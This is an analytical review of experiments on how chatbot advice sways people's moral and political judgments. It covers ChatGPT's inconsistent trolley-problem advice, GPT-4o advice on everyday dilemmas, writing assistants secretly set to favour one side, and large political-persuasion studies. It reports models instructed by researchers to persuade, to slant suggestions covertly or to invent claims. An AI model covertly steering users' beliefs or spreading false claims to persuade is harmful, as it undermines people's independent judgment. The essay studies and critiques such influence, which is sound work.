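In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) measured how ChatGPT's advice affects people's moral judgments. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they repeatedly asked it, in varying words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each of 1,851 Americans. They told half of the participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and the rest that it came from an unnamed moral adviser.

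Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

The analysis includes only the 767 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. In the bridge dilemma, 63 percent approved of pushing the stranger after reading ChatGPT's advice in favor, compared with 25 percent after reading its advice against. When the same words came from the moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. Advice also influenced judgments in the switch dilemma, though less strongly.

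Krügel and colleagues conclude that the effect was almost the same whether or not people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. That somewhat overstates the similarity in the bridge dilemma, where the two recommendations produced a gap of 38 percentage points with ChatGPT and 55 with the moral adviser. The difference between the gaps narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). The exclusions are also a concern, because the 41 percent who remembered the details may have paid the most attention to the advice. And since nobody judged the dilemmas without advice, each gap combines the effects of two opposite recommendations, as does Franzen and Mader's figure for Swiss politics.

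After giving their judgment, 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but only 67 percent thought the other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues infer that people underestimate ChatGPT's influence on them.

The 80 percent figure does not show this by itself. A gap of 38 points means that at least 38 percent of people would have answered differently if they had received the opposite advice. But without advice, each of them would have given one of the two answers, so only one of the two recommendations could have changed it. Averaged over both groups, the advice therefore changed the answers of at least 19 percent, which is close to the 20 percent who admitted it.

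The answers that participants thought they would have given without advice are better evidence that they did not know how the advice had affected them. If they had known, these hypothetical answers should have been much the same whichever advice they had read. But the answers leaned towards that advice, in most cases about as strongly as the real answers did. The number of people who said they had changed their minds may be about right, but they do not seem to be the people who actually changed them.

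### Advice with the argument removed

The researchers described ChatGPT's arguments in that experiment as "well-phrased but not particularly deep". Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) ran a second experiment to find out whether the arguments had made any difference. They reported it in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* and in a journal article, *Justification optional* (2026). They reused two of ChatGPT's earlier answers, one for the sacrifice and one against. Half of the participants read the whole answer, and the other half read only the sentence with the recommendation. All 1,269 people in the final sample judged the bridge dilemma.

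The table shows how many of them approved of pushing the stranger.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Bare recommendations worked at least as well as reasoned ones. Averaged over the two sources, the gap was 50 points with an argument and about 56 without. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of adding an argument, calculated from the group sizes, runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 3. This is good evidence that these arguments did not help. They may have contained little new, though, because anyone who reads the bridge dilemma can already see that five lives are more than one and that pushing the man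 would kill him.

The label may have mattered slightly. When the advice came with an argument, the gap was smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral adviser, much as in 2023. The researchers' overall tests found no difference between the groups, but comparing these two gaps directly gives a P value of about .03. This is one of several comparisons that could be picked from the table, so it is only a hint that people discount reasoned advice from a chatbot a little.

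Krügel and colleagues also asked participants how plausible the advice was and how much moral authority the adviser had. Among people who had followed reasoned advice, those advised by ChatGPT gave the adviser less authority (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6) but found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), even though the text was the same. The researchers think people followed the advice first and then justified this to themselves. On this account, people advised by ChatGPT could not appeal to its authority, so they told themselves that its advice was good.

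They dismiss the alternative explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because its advice seemed plausible, arguing that it could hold only if random assignment had failed. But they compared only people who had followed the advice, and random assignment does not make the followers in two groups alike. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's authority may follow its advice only when it seems plausible, whereas someone who respects a human adviser may follow less plausible advice.

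### Selling a laptop to an uncle

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, because few people will ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge. The conflicts included the laptop sale and whether to miss a birthday party for a concert by a favourite band.

In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written. Each participant received either only altruistic advice or only selfish advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", a fictitious adviser with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

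Participants who received altruistic advice gave answers about 13 points more altruistic under one label and 15 points under the other. Landes and colleagues conclude that the chatbot and the philosopher were equally persuasive, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was altruistic, more trustworthy. The advice influenced people even when it came from the source they trusted less. But the 2-point difference between the labels has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, almost as large as the effect of the advice, so the study is too small to show that the label made no difference.

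The second study tested whether the quality of a chatbot's earlier advice matters. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was presented as an experimental chatbot that the researchers wanted to improve but was actually GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. The researchers then showed everyone sensible advice, prepared beforehand, on their original dilemma, and participants answered it again.

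Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, whichever version people had used. This figure includes movement away from the advice, so it overstates the advice's influence. The average movement towards the advice, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, was about 13 points.

In the third study, 663 people used only the useful version and received only selfish advice. One group received the advice with the same good reasons as before. Another received a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the text equally long. A third group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at a price of $200.

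The table gives the average movement towards the advice in both studies. The figure for good reasons in the third study is an estimate that assumes groups of equal size.

| Study | Earlier advice | Final advice | Points towards the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Useful | Altruistic, good reasons | 6 |
| Second | Useless | Altruistic, good reasons | 11 |
| Second | Useful | Selfish, good reasons | 18 |
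| Second | Useless | Selfish, good reasons | 18 |
| Third | Useful | Selfish, good reasons | 10 |
| Third | Useful | Selfish, no reasons | 7 |
| Third | Useful | Selfish, absurd reasons | −7 |

The result for the chatbot's record is fairly solid. Altruistic and selfish advice pushed people about 24 points apart with the useful version and 29 points apart with the useless one. Given the margin of error, a poor record could have reduced the chatbot's influence by about 5 points at most.

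The comparison between good reasons and none is less conclusive. Good reasons seem to have moved people about 3 points further than a bare recommendation, and the data are compatible with anything from 1 point less to 7 points more. Landes and colleagues call the two equally persuasive because the difference was not statistically significant, but a 7-point gain would mean that good reasons doubled the effect of a bare recommendation. Krügel and colleagues' larger experiment makes so large a gain less likely, though only for a dilemma where the reasons on each side are very familiar.

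Absurd reasons pushed people away from the advice, which the researchers had not predicted. Participants also seem to have been unaware of this effect. All three groups agreed to about the same extent that they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended, although absurd advice had moved people in the opposite direction from the other advice.

None of these participants had asked for moral advice, and people who seek it out may respond differently. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, surveyed 695 Americans and found that the more religious ones asked chatbots for moral advice more often, mainly because they sought moral advice from more sources in general. Such people might defer to a chatbot more readily, or treat its answer as one opinion among many.

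### Whether the results show deference

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot one answer at a time, checking that the advice seems good enough and then adopting it without weighing the reasons. This would explain why a recommendation without reasons influenced people but absurd advice did not.

The source of the advice hardly seems to matter, however, which is odd if people are deferring to it. People defer to a physicist because of the physicist's expertise, and would stop if the physicist turned out to be a fraud. Participants who had just read about interpretive dance and potted plants had good reason to stop, but the advice still influenced them, so by the first of the two tests they were not deferring.

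The researchers answer that a sensible piece of advice can restore enough credibility by itself. The ratings support this, since participants who had thought the useless version very poor rated it as average after reading its final advice. Still, if people adopt any competent-looking recommendation, whoever it comes from, "suggestibility" may describe them better than "deference".

Participants may also have changed their answers without deferring to the advice, because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. This is a particular risk in the second and third studies, which asked the same question before and after the advice. The results for the absurd advice count against the simplest version of this explanation, because participants who were trying to please the researchers should have followed that advice too. But they may have thought the researchers wanted them to reject nonsense,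 so the design does not fully rule out the explanation.

In other experiments, some kinds of advice influenced people more than others, which is also hard to explain by a general wish to oblige. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others. Advice to follow a moral rule reliably changed people's choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no difference. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, likewise found that people moved towards an AI's advice especially when it was based on rules.

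These findings fit poorly with the bridge experiments, where 63 to 77 percent of the people whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger approved of doing so, which most people normally reject. Krügel and colleagues asked each person for only one judgment, which makes an experiment's purpose harder to guess. But the recommendation came immediately before the question, and the design does not rule out that some people simply went along with it.

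Krügel and colleagues prefer another explanation, that advice offers an easy way out of a painful choice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some support. In two studies with 1,925 people, those with a stronger fear of being wrong were more open to advice from both ChatGPT and experts, while trust in AI was unrelated to ChatGPT's influence. This fits the explanation because people who mainly want relief from a decision have little reason to care who provides it.

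The wish to escape a decision may explain the bridge results, but it does not explain the laptop results well. Participants in the second and third studies had already made their choice before they saw any advice, so they had no decision left to escape, and selling a used laptop is unlikely to cause much anguish. Escape is also only partly an alternative explanation to deference. A person who takes somebody else's answer to avoid deciding has still adopted it because somebody gave it, and the wish to escape explains why they did so.

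The most serious rival explanation is that a recommendation without reasons prompts people to think of reasons themselves. Someone told to sell the laptop for $300 can easily find uses for another $100, and may think that the uncle will understand. The text without reasons even repeated the better price. If people supply the obvious reasons themselves, printing them below the recommendation should add little.

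None of the experiments rules this out. Participants in the third study said that the good reasons contained more new considerations than the bare recommendation and made them rethink their answer more. If they were right, the reasons gave them new information but added little persuasion, which favours deference. But the study may have missed a larger difference in persuasion, and participants were poor judges of what had influenced them.

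People's explanations of their choices also do not establish whether they deferred to the advice or responded to reasons. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a military field study, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly. Those who complied gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer deaths were better, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have thought of the reasons afterwards to justify a choice the robot had influenced.

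Researchers could test for deference by giving some people a chatbot's recommendation without reasons, and telling others that a coin toss had selected the same recommendation. Nobody has grounds to defer to a coin, but a recommendation chosen that way can still draw attention to an option, offer a way out of a hard choice and hint at what the researchers want. Only the extra shift toward the recommendation in the chatbot group would be evidence of deference.

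If people mostly find their own reasons, the objections about understanding and moral growth would be much weaker. But the chatbot would still influence which reasons they looked for. In December 2022, ChatGPT could give different answers in different conversations when asked about sacrificing one life to save five. Depending on the answer they read, people would have looked for reasons to save the five or to spare the one, and in either case they might have thought they had reached their conclusion by themselves.

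## From laboratory yielding to contested value questions

ChatGPT's inconsistent advice about the trolley problem influenced people in both directions. A chatbot that took the same side every time could move many people toward that side. This would matter most on contested value questions, which are moral or political questions that informed people disagree about and no accepted test can settle. Examples are whether the law should permit abortion and how heavily a state should tax inheritances.

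Most experiments on yielding to machines asked about other things, such as the length of lines or the number of people in a photograph. Five premises are needed to get from their results to a prediction about contested value questions:

1. People yield when they are unsure of their own answer and think the source is more capable than they are.
2. Many people are unsure about contested value questions and credit AI with competence on them.
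3. People who say they do not trust AI are influenced by it anyway.
4. The questions in the experiments are enough like the real ones.
5. What changes is private belief, and the change lasts.

If all five premises hold, many people will come to defer to AI on these questions. Researchers have run large experiments on political opinions since 2023, so we can check this conclusion directly as well as the premises.

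### Doubt and perceived competence

The first premise has good support on factual tasks. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 33 percent of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

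Doubt about values, however, can differ from doubt about faces. Someone who hesitates over assisted dying may know all the relevant facts but be torn between relieving suffering and protecting frail patients from pressure. A more capable adviser has no missing fact to give her, because her doubt is about which of the two matters more.

But few people know all the relevant facts. Most value questions depend partly on facts that an adviser could know better, such as how often relatives put pressure on patients where assisted dying is legal. People also yield somewhat when the adviser offers no facts, as the Heidelberg participants did to the bots' views on economic policy. The first premise therefore seems to apply to value questions in a weaker form.

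The second premise is weaker. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. On scales from 0 to 100, the median rating was 74 for confidence in their opinion but 56 for knowledge of the issue. Most people apparently feel fairly sure of their political opinions, even on subjects they do not claim to know well.

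People also generally don't credit AI with moral competence when asked in the abstract. The capability-personalization framework gives one reason to expect this, and Meincke and colleagues' participants usually preferred to consult a human expert on ethics. But someone who doubts that a machine understands right and wrong can still find a particular answer well informed and sensible, and that may be enough for a chatbot to have some influence.

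### Whether distrust protects people

Knowing that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to stop it from persuading people who distrust AI. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no source. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect.

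A label identifies the author but gives readers no reason to be wary. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gave some participants a reason by warning them, before they talked with ChatGPT, that it was biased against their own political party. All 2,144 participants were American, and each held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. They discussed that view with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' position.

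Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, 28 percent less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken view, 34 percent completely reversed their position without a warning and 22 percent did so with the strongest warning. Participants who had read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

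DiGiuseppe and Robison emphasise that most of the persuasion remained despite the warning. But everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot, and the researchers had selected people who agreed with a mistaken view. Some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, the chatbot's effect was 0.90, and the warning removed 0.34 of that, or 38 percent.

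*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that short warnings reduced AI's influence, in two experiments with 3,208 people. Distrust may also protect people by keeping them from asking a chatbot in the first place, which these experiments can't measure. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made participants less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

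The third premise therefore needs a qualification. A general lack of trust in AI does little to protect people who are already reading its arguments, but a specific reason to think the AI is on the other side helps somewhat.

### Tipping and abortion

Researchers often choose topics on which few people hold firm views. Lee and Lee did so for their value tasks with groups of AI agents. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, chose the question of whether social media is good for society partly because views on it were not too entrenched for debate. Such topics suit experiments that have to detect changes in people's views, but the results may exaggerate how much those views would change on other questions.

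Suppose a chatbot gives two people the same reply: "Having weighed the main arguments, I would leave this to the people concerned." The first is a student who asked whether customers must always tip. He has never thought much about it and could have accepted either answer. The second is a nurse who asked whether the law should permit abortion. She has opposed it since her teens, and her faith and many of her friendships are tied to that view.

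The earlier formula for deciding between one's own answer and another source's shows how differently they might respond, even if they trusted the chatbot equally. Say that both think it is right about such matters 70 percent of the time. The student gives his own leaning a 50 percent chance of being right, so after the chatbot disagrees, he should give its answer a probability of 70 percent. The nurse is 98 percent sure, so for her the figure is

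(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.05

In practice she would probably trust the chatbot less than he does. Nobody can look up how often a chatbot has been right about morality, so she has to judge it by its answers to questions she feels sure about, and its answer on abortion counts against it. She also knows the argument for leaving the decision to the people concerned and has had a reply to it for years.

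The chatbot might still influence her on related factual questions, since people can hold firm views on a value question and be quite unsure of the facts around it. If it told her how many women travel abroad when their own country bans abortion, she might change her mind about what a ban would achieve but not about abortion itself.

### Political conversations with chatbots

The largest experiments on AI persuasion covered a much wider range of questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues, including immigration, healthcare and taxation. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.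 A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points on average compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Those people had more room to move, and some may have disagreed only weakly. For the first ten issues, the researchers chose positions with moderate public support. Moderate average support does not show that people held their views weakly, since it can also come from two equally large camps with strong opposing views.

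Election experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, provide better evidence about firm views. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the chatbot moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, and that even people with strong party loyalties changed their ratings.

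The shift was less than half the average for policy issues in Britain. The two sets of experiments differed in country, models and length of conversation, but the gap is consistent with firm views reducing a chatbot's influence without eliminating it. Vargiu and Nai's account therefore supports a cautious version of the fourth premise, in which laboratory results on mild topics show the right direction of influence but too large an effect.

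### The part played by arguments

These experiments confirm that AI can change political opinions, but it is less clear that people were deferring to it. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that arguments caused much of the change. Of eight persuasion strategies, the most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than half a point on average.

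Conversation also increased persuasion. In two comparisons, talking with a model was 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by a similar model, or about 10 points against 7. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one in two American studies. The British experiments were unusually large and could detect differences that smaller ones would miss, but the results may also differ because of how much information the models gave.

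A later series of experiments tested AI against skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited champion debaters, professional canvassers and members of the public to argue for positions on ten British policy issues in online chats. Compared with a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political, people who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points, and people who talked to an AI persuader moved about 14. But when the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages as short as the debaters', it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

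The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the experiment does not prove that the claims themselves made the difference. But the number of claims predicted persuasion among human persuaders too.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the AI's advantage could not have depended on participants being told it was an AI, though some may have guessed. This is a serious problem for the inference from laboratory yielding. The conclusion that AI will change people's opinions looks right, but people may change their opinions because of the AI's arguments, with little regard for the fact that it is an AI.

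People who respond to reasons on a value question may still defer on the facts behind those reasons. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, so a person who finds the argument convincing has usually taken most of its facts on trust. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with persuasion.

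In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. False claims did not seem to be more persuasive in themselves, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. A listener who cannot tell true claims from false ones is still vulnerable to whoever built or instructed the model.

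### Writing assistants with opinions

AI can also influence people less openly than a chatbot that argues for a position, while it helps them write. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

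Participants who received suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Accepting a suggestion saves typing, which could explain this result, but in a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The effects on survey answers were small by the usual standards (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one).

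Most participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced, and only 15 percent thought it lacked knowledge or expertise. People may therefore see AI as competent on a contested question when they experience it as a helpful tool, even if they would not choose it as a moral adviser.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how this influence comes about. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an opinionated assistant, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then evaluated the suggested idea and built on it instead of searching their own memory for one. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after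 accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers nevertheless felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

This resembles the rival explanation for the bare moral recommendations, that a suggestion leads people to find reasons themselves. A person who writes three sentences supporting a suggested idea has produced those reasons herself, and may sincerely think the view is her own. She has not deferred to the assistant in the ordinary sense, because she may not realise that its suggestions favoured a view.

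The opinionated assistants were extreme cases, and the original experiment covered a single topic. Bhat and colleagues cite later work in which such assistants also changed people's views on a range of other social issues. Röttger and colleagues tested leading models without instructing them to take sides. Participants wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited an AI-written version as needed until it reflected their view. They made edits only 23 percent of the time and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

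Other people who read the paragraphs rated the opinions in the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up experiment, warning writers that it tends to do so did not make them edit more or choose their own version more often. The study measured how readers perceived the opinions, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. But if such paragraphs fill online discussions, they could mislead people about what others believe.

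### Private belief and durability

Participants in these experiments typed their answers into a survey with no group to hear them, so their answers were more private than those in Asch's classroom. They could still have been trying to please the researchers, although only about 14 percent of Jakesch and colleagues' participants mentioned that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

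A change that lasts for months is hard to attribute to politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first 2025 experiment after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. According to PsyPost, about a third of the effect on voters' preferences remained some weeks later.

The 2026 series has the longest follow-up. Between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

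The other six sevenths may not have been only compliance, because a person can be sincerely convinced in October and by June have forgotten the argument or heard a better one on the other side. The fifth premise is right that some private beliefs change, but a single conversation has only a small lasting effect on political attitudes.

Changes in factual beliefs may last longer than changes in political attitudes. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, with no significant recovery after two months. One possible reason is that a specific piece of evidence against a conspiracy theory remains a good objection whenever the theory comes up, while fresh news and friends' opinions can keep changing a political attitude.

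Many people consult chatbots every day, so the effect of one conversation may be the wrong quantity to measure. Existing experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop responding to arguments they have already heard.

### How much reliance is too much

Whether these effects are a cause for concern depends partly on how much people ought to rely on AI. For factual tasks, this has a precise answer. The earlier calculation of the best weight of advice, which assumed an equally accurate adviser, extends to a better or worse one. If V₁ is the average squared error of the person's own estimates and V₂ that of the adviser's, the best weight is

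V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

If V₁ is 4 and V₂ is 1, the best weight to give the advice is 0.8, so someone who gives it 0.95 relies on it too much and someone who gives it 0.3 too little. With yes-or-no questions, researchers can count how often people abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, as Tsuchiya and Baba did.

Both V₁ and V₂ measure distance from the true answer. A contested value question has no accepted test for that answer, so neither quantity can be measured and the formula gives no best weight. The Heidelberg participants gave the bots' policy views a weight of about 0.23. Someone who thinks the bots favoured a bad policy will call this too much, and someone who likes the policy may be pleased, but neither is describing an error in how the participants used advice.

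An alternative is to judge how people reach their view. By this standard, a person relies too much on AI if she would have adopted the opposite advice just as readily. The 38-point gap between people who read ChatGPT's two recommendations about the man on the bridge then looks worrying, because chance determined which one they read.

But this standard is too strict. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should lean towards conviction, even though she would have leaned towards acquittal had she heard only the defence. An undecided person can reasonably move towards whichever good argument she happens to hear, provided she holds her new view tentatively and listens to the other side when she can. Over-reliance would then mean ceasing to consider other arguments too soon, which a single measurement after one conversation cannot detect.

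Another option is to ask whether people would approve of the influence if they knew about it. Röttger and colleagues' results show how hard this is to apply. The writers in their study objected to seeming more extreme, but still chose the AI's paragraphs after a warning that this could happen. Either their choices or their stated objections might reflect what they really want.

Even on value questions, researchers can still measure some over-reliance, because arguments about values contain factual claims. If a chatbot misstates how much a tax raised and a participant repeats the false figure a week later, she has relied too much on the chatbot on that point, whatever the right level of tax is. Researchers could report separately how many false claims people come to believe and how far their opinions move.

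### Yielding to the machine or to those behind it

People may accept a chatbot's answer for reasons other than deference to the machine itself. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her city should introduce rent control, and the chatbot advises against it. She might think it has reasoned well, or that it is passing on what economists have concluded. She might also take its answer as a sign of what most people think, since language models learn from a great deal of human writing. If she distrusts the company that made it, she might see the answer as the company's own politics.

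These interpretations justify different responses. Economists' agreement is good evidence about how rent control affects housing supply, but much weaker evidence about how to weigh tenants' security against that supply. A public majority can be a reason to compromise and can also exert normative influence, as human majorities did in the experiments on Swiss politics. A company's preference is not evidence for factual claims or value judgments.

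Few experiments separate these sources. Gallegos and colleagues' human and AI labels both referred to an "expert", so comparing them could not isolate the effect of expertise. Unlabeled messages were about as persuasive as labeled ones, so people seem to have responded mainly to the content. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the economists' consensus, so it may have succeeded partly because the economists' arguments were good.

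DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings hint at the company's role. One version said only that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, and it reduced persuasion by 23 percent. A stronger version, which added information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a picture of him with a politician from that party, reduced it by 28 percent. The difference is too small to show that the company's politics had a separate effect. Both versions had a larger effect than a warning that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured. Participants seem to have been bothered by the thought that the chatbot favoured their opponents.

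A direct test would give all participants the same recommendation on a value question and vary only its stated source. Some would be told that it was the model's own conclusion, and others that the model was summarising expert opinion, reporting a poll or following company policy. If people changed their answers mainly when they thought the recommendation came from experts or a majority, the effect would be ordinary informational or normative influence delivered through a machine.

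### Small shifts in one direction

A weak influence on individuals can still change a group's decision if it pushes many people the same way. In an invented example, a region votes on whether to allow a new airport. Without AI influence, 49,500 people would vote yes and 50,500 no. But 40,000 of the voters use the same chatbot, which leans slightly towards yes. It changes the votes of 2 percent of its users, 800 people, from no to yes. The yes side then wins by 50,300 votes to 49,700.

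If half of those users had a different chatbot that leaned equally slightly towards no, each chatbot would change 400 votes in opposite directions and the original result would stand. The shared direction of the influence therefore matters as much as its size. Friends and relatives also influence one another's votes, but a region's 40,000 friends and relatives do not all lean the same way.

An effect of this size would also be hard to detect. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a 2-percentage-point difference between two groups that are each split almost evenly. Most experiments on conformity to machines had fewer than 100 per group.

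The experimental results cannot simply replace the invented 2 percent. A shift of 1.9 points on an opinion scale, like the one that remained after several months in the 2026 experiments, changes a vote only if the person was already very close to the dividing line. The researchers also paid people to take part in long political conversations, and far fewer people may be willing to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about an airport without being paid. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

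It is also uncertain whether real chatbots push in the same direction. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found a left-wing slant in language models' writing about American politics. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all changed how writers came across in similar ways and made the writers' paragraphs more alike. But making opinions seem more extreme does not push them towards one side, and could leave an even split unchanged while making the two camps look further apart.

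A shared lean can be unintentional. Vargiu and Nai warn that models may have more information about one side of a question than the other and so spread uneven inaccuracies, even when instructed to be truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that companies can also decide which positions their models will argue for. Competing campaigns that use the same model would all depend on that decision.

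Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months, which limits its influence on what a society comes to believe. But a vote records what people think on one day, so a conversation in the week before it could affect the result even if the voter later changes her mind back.
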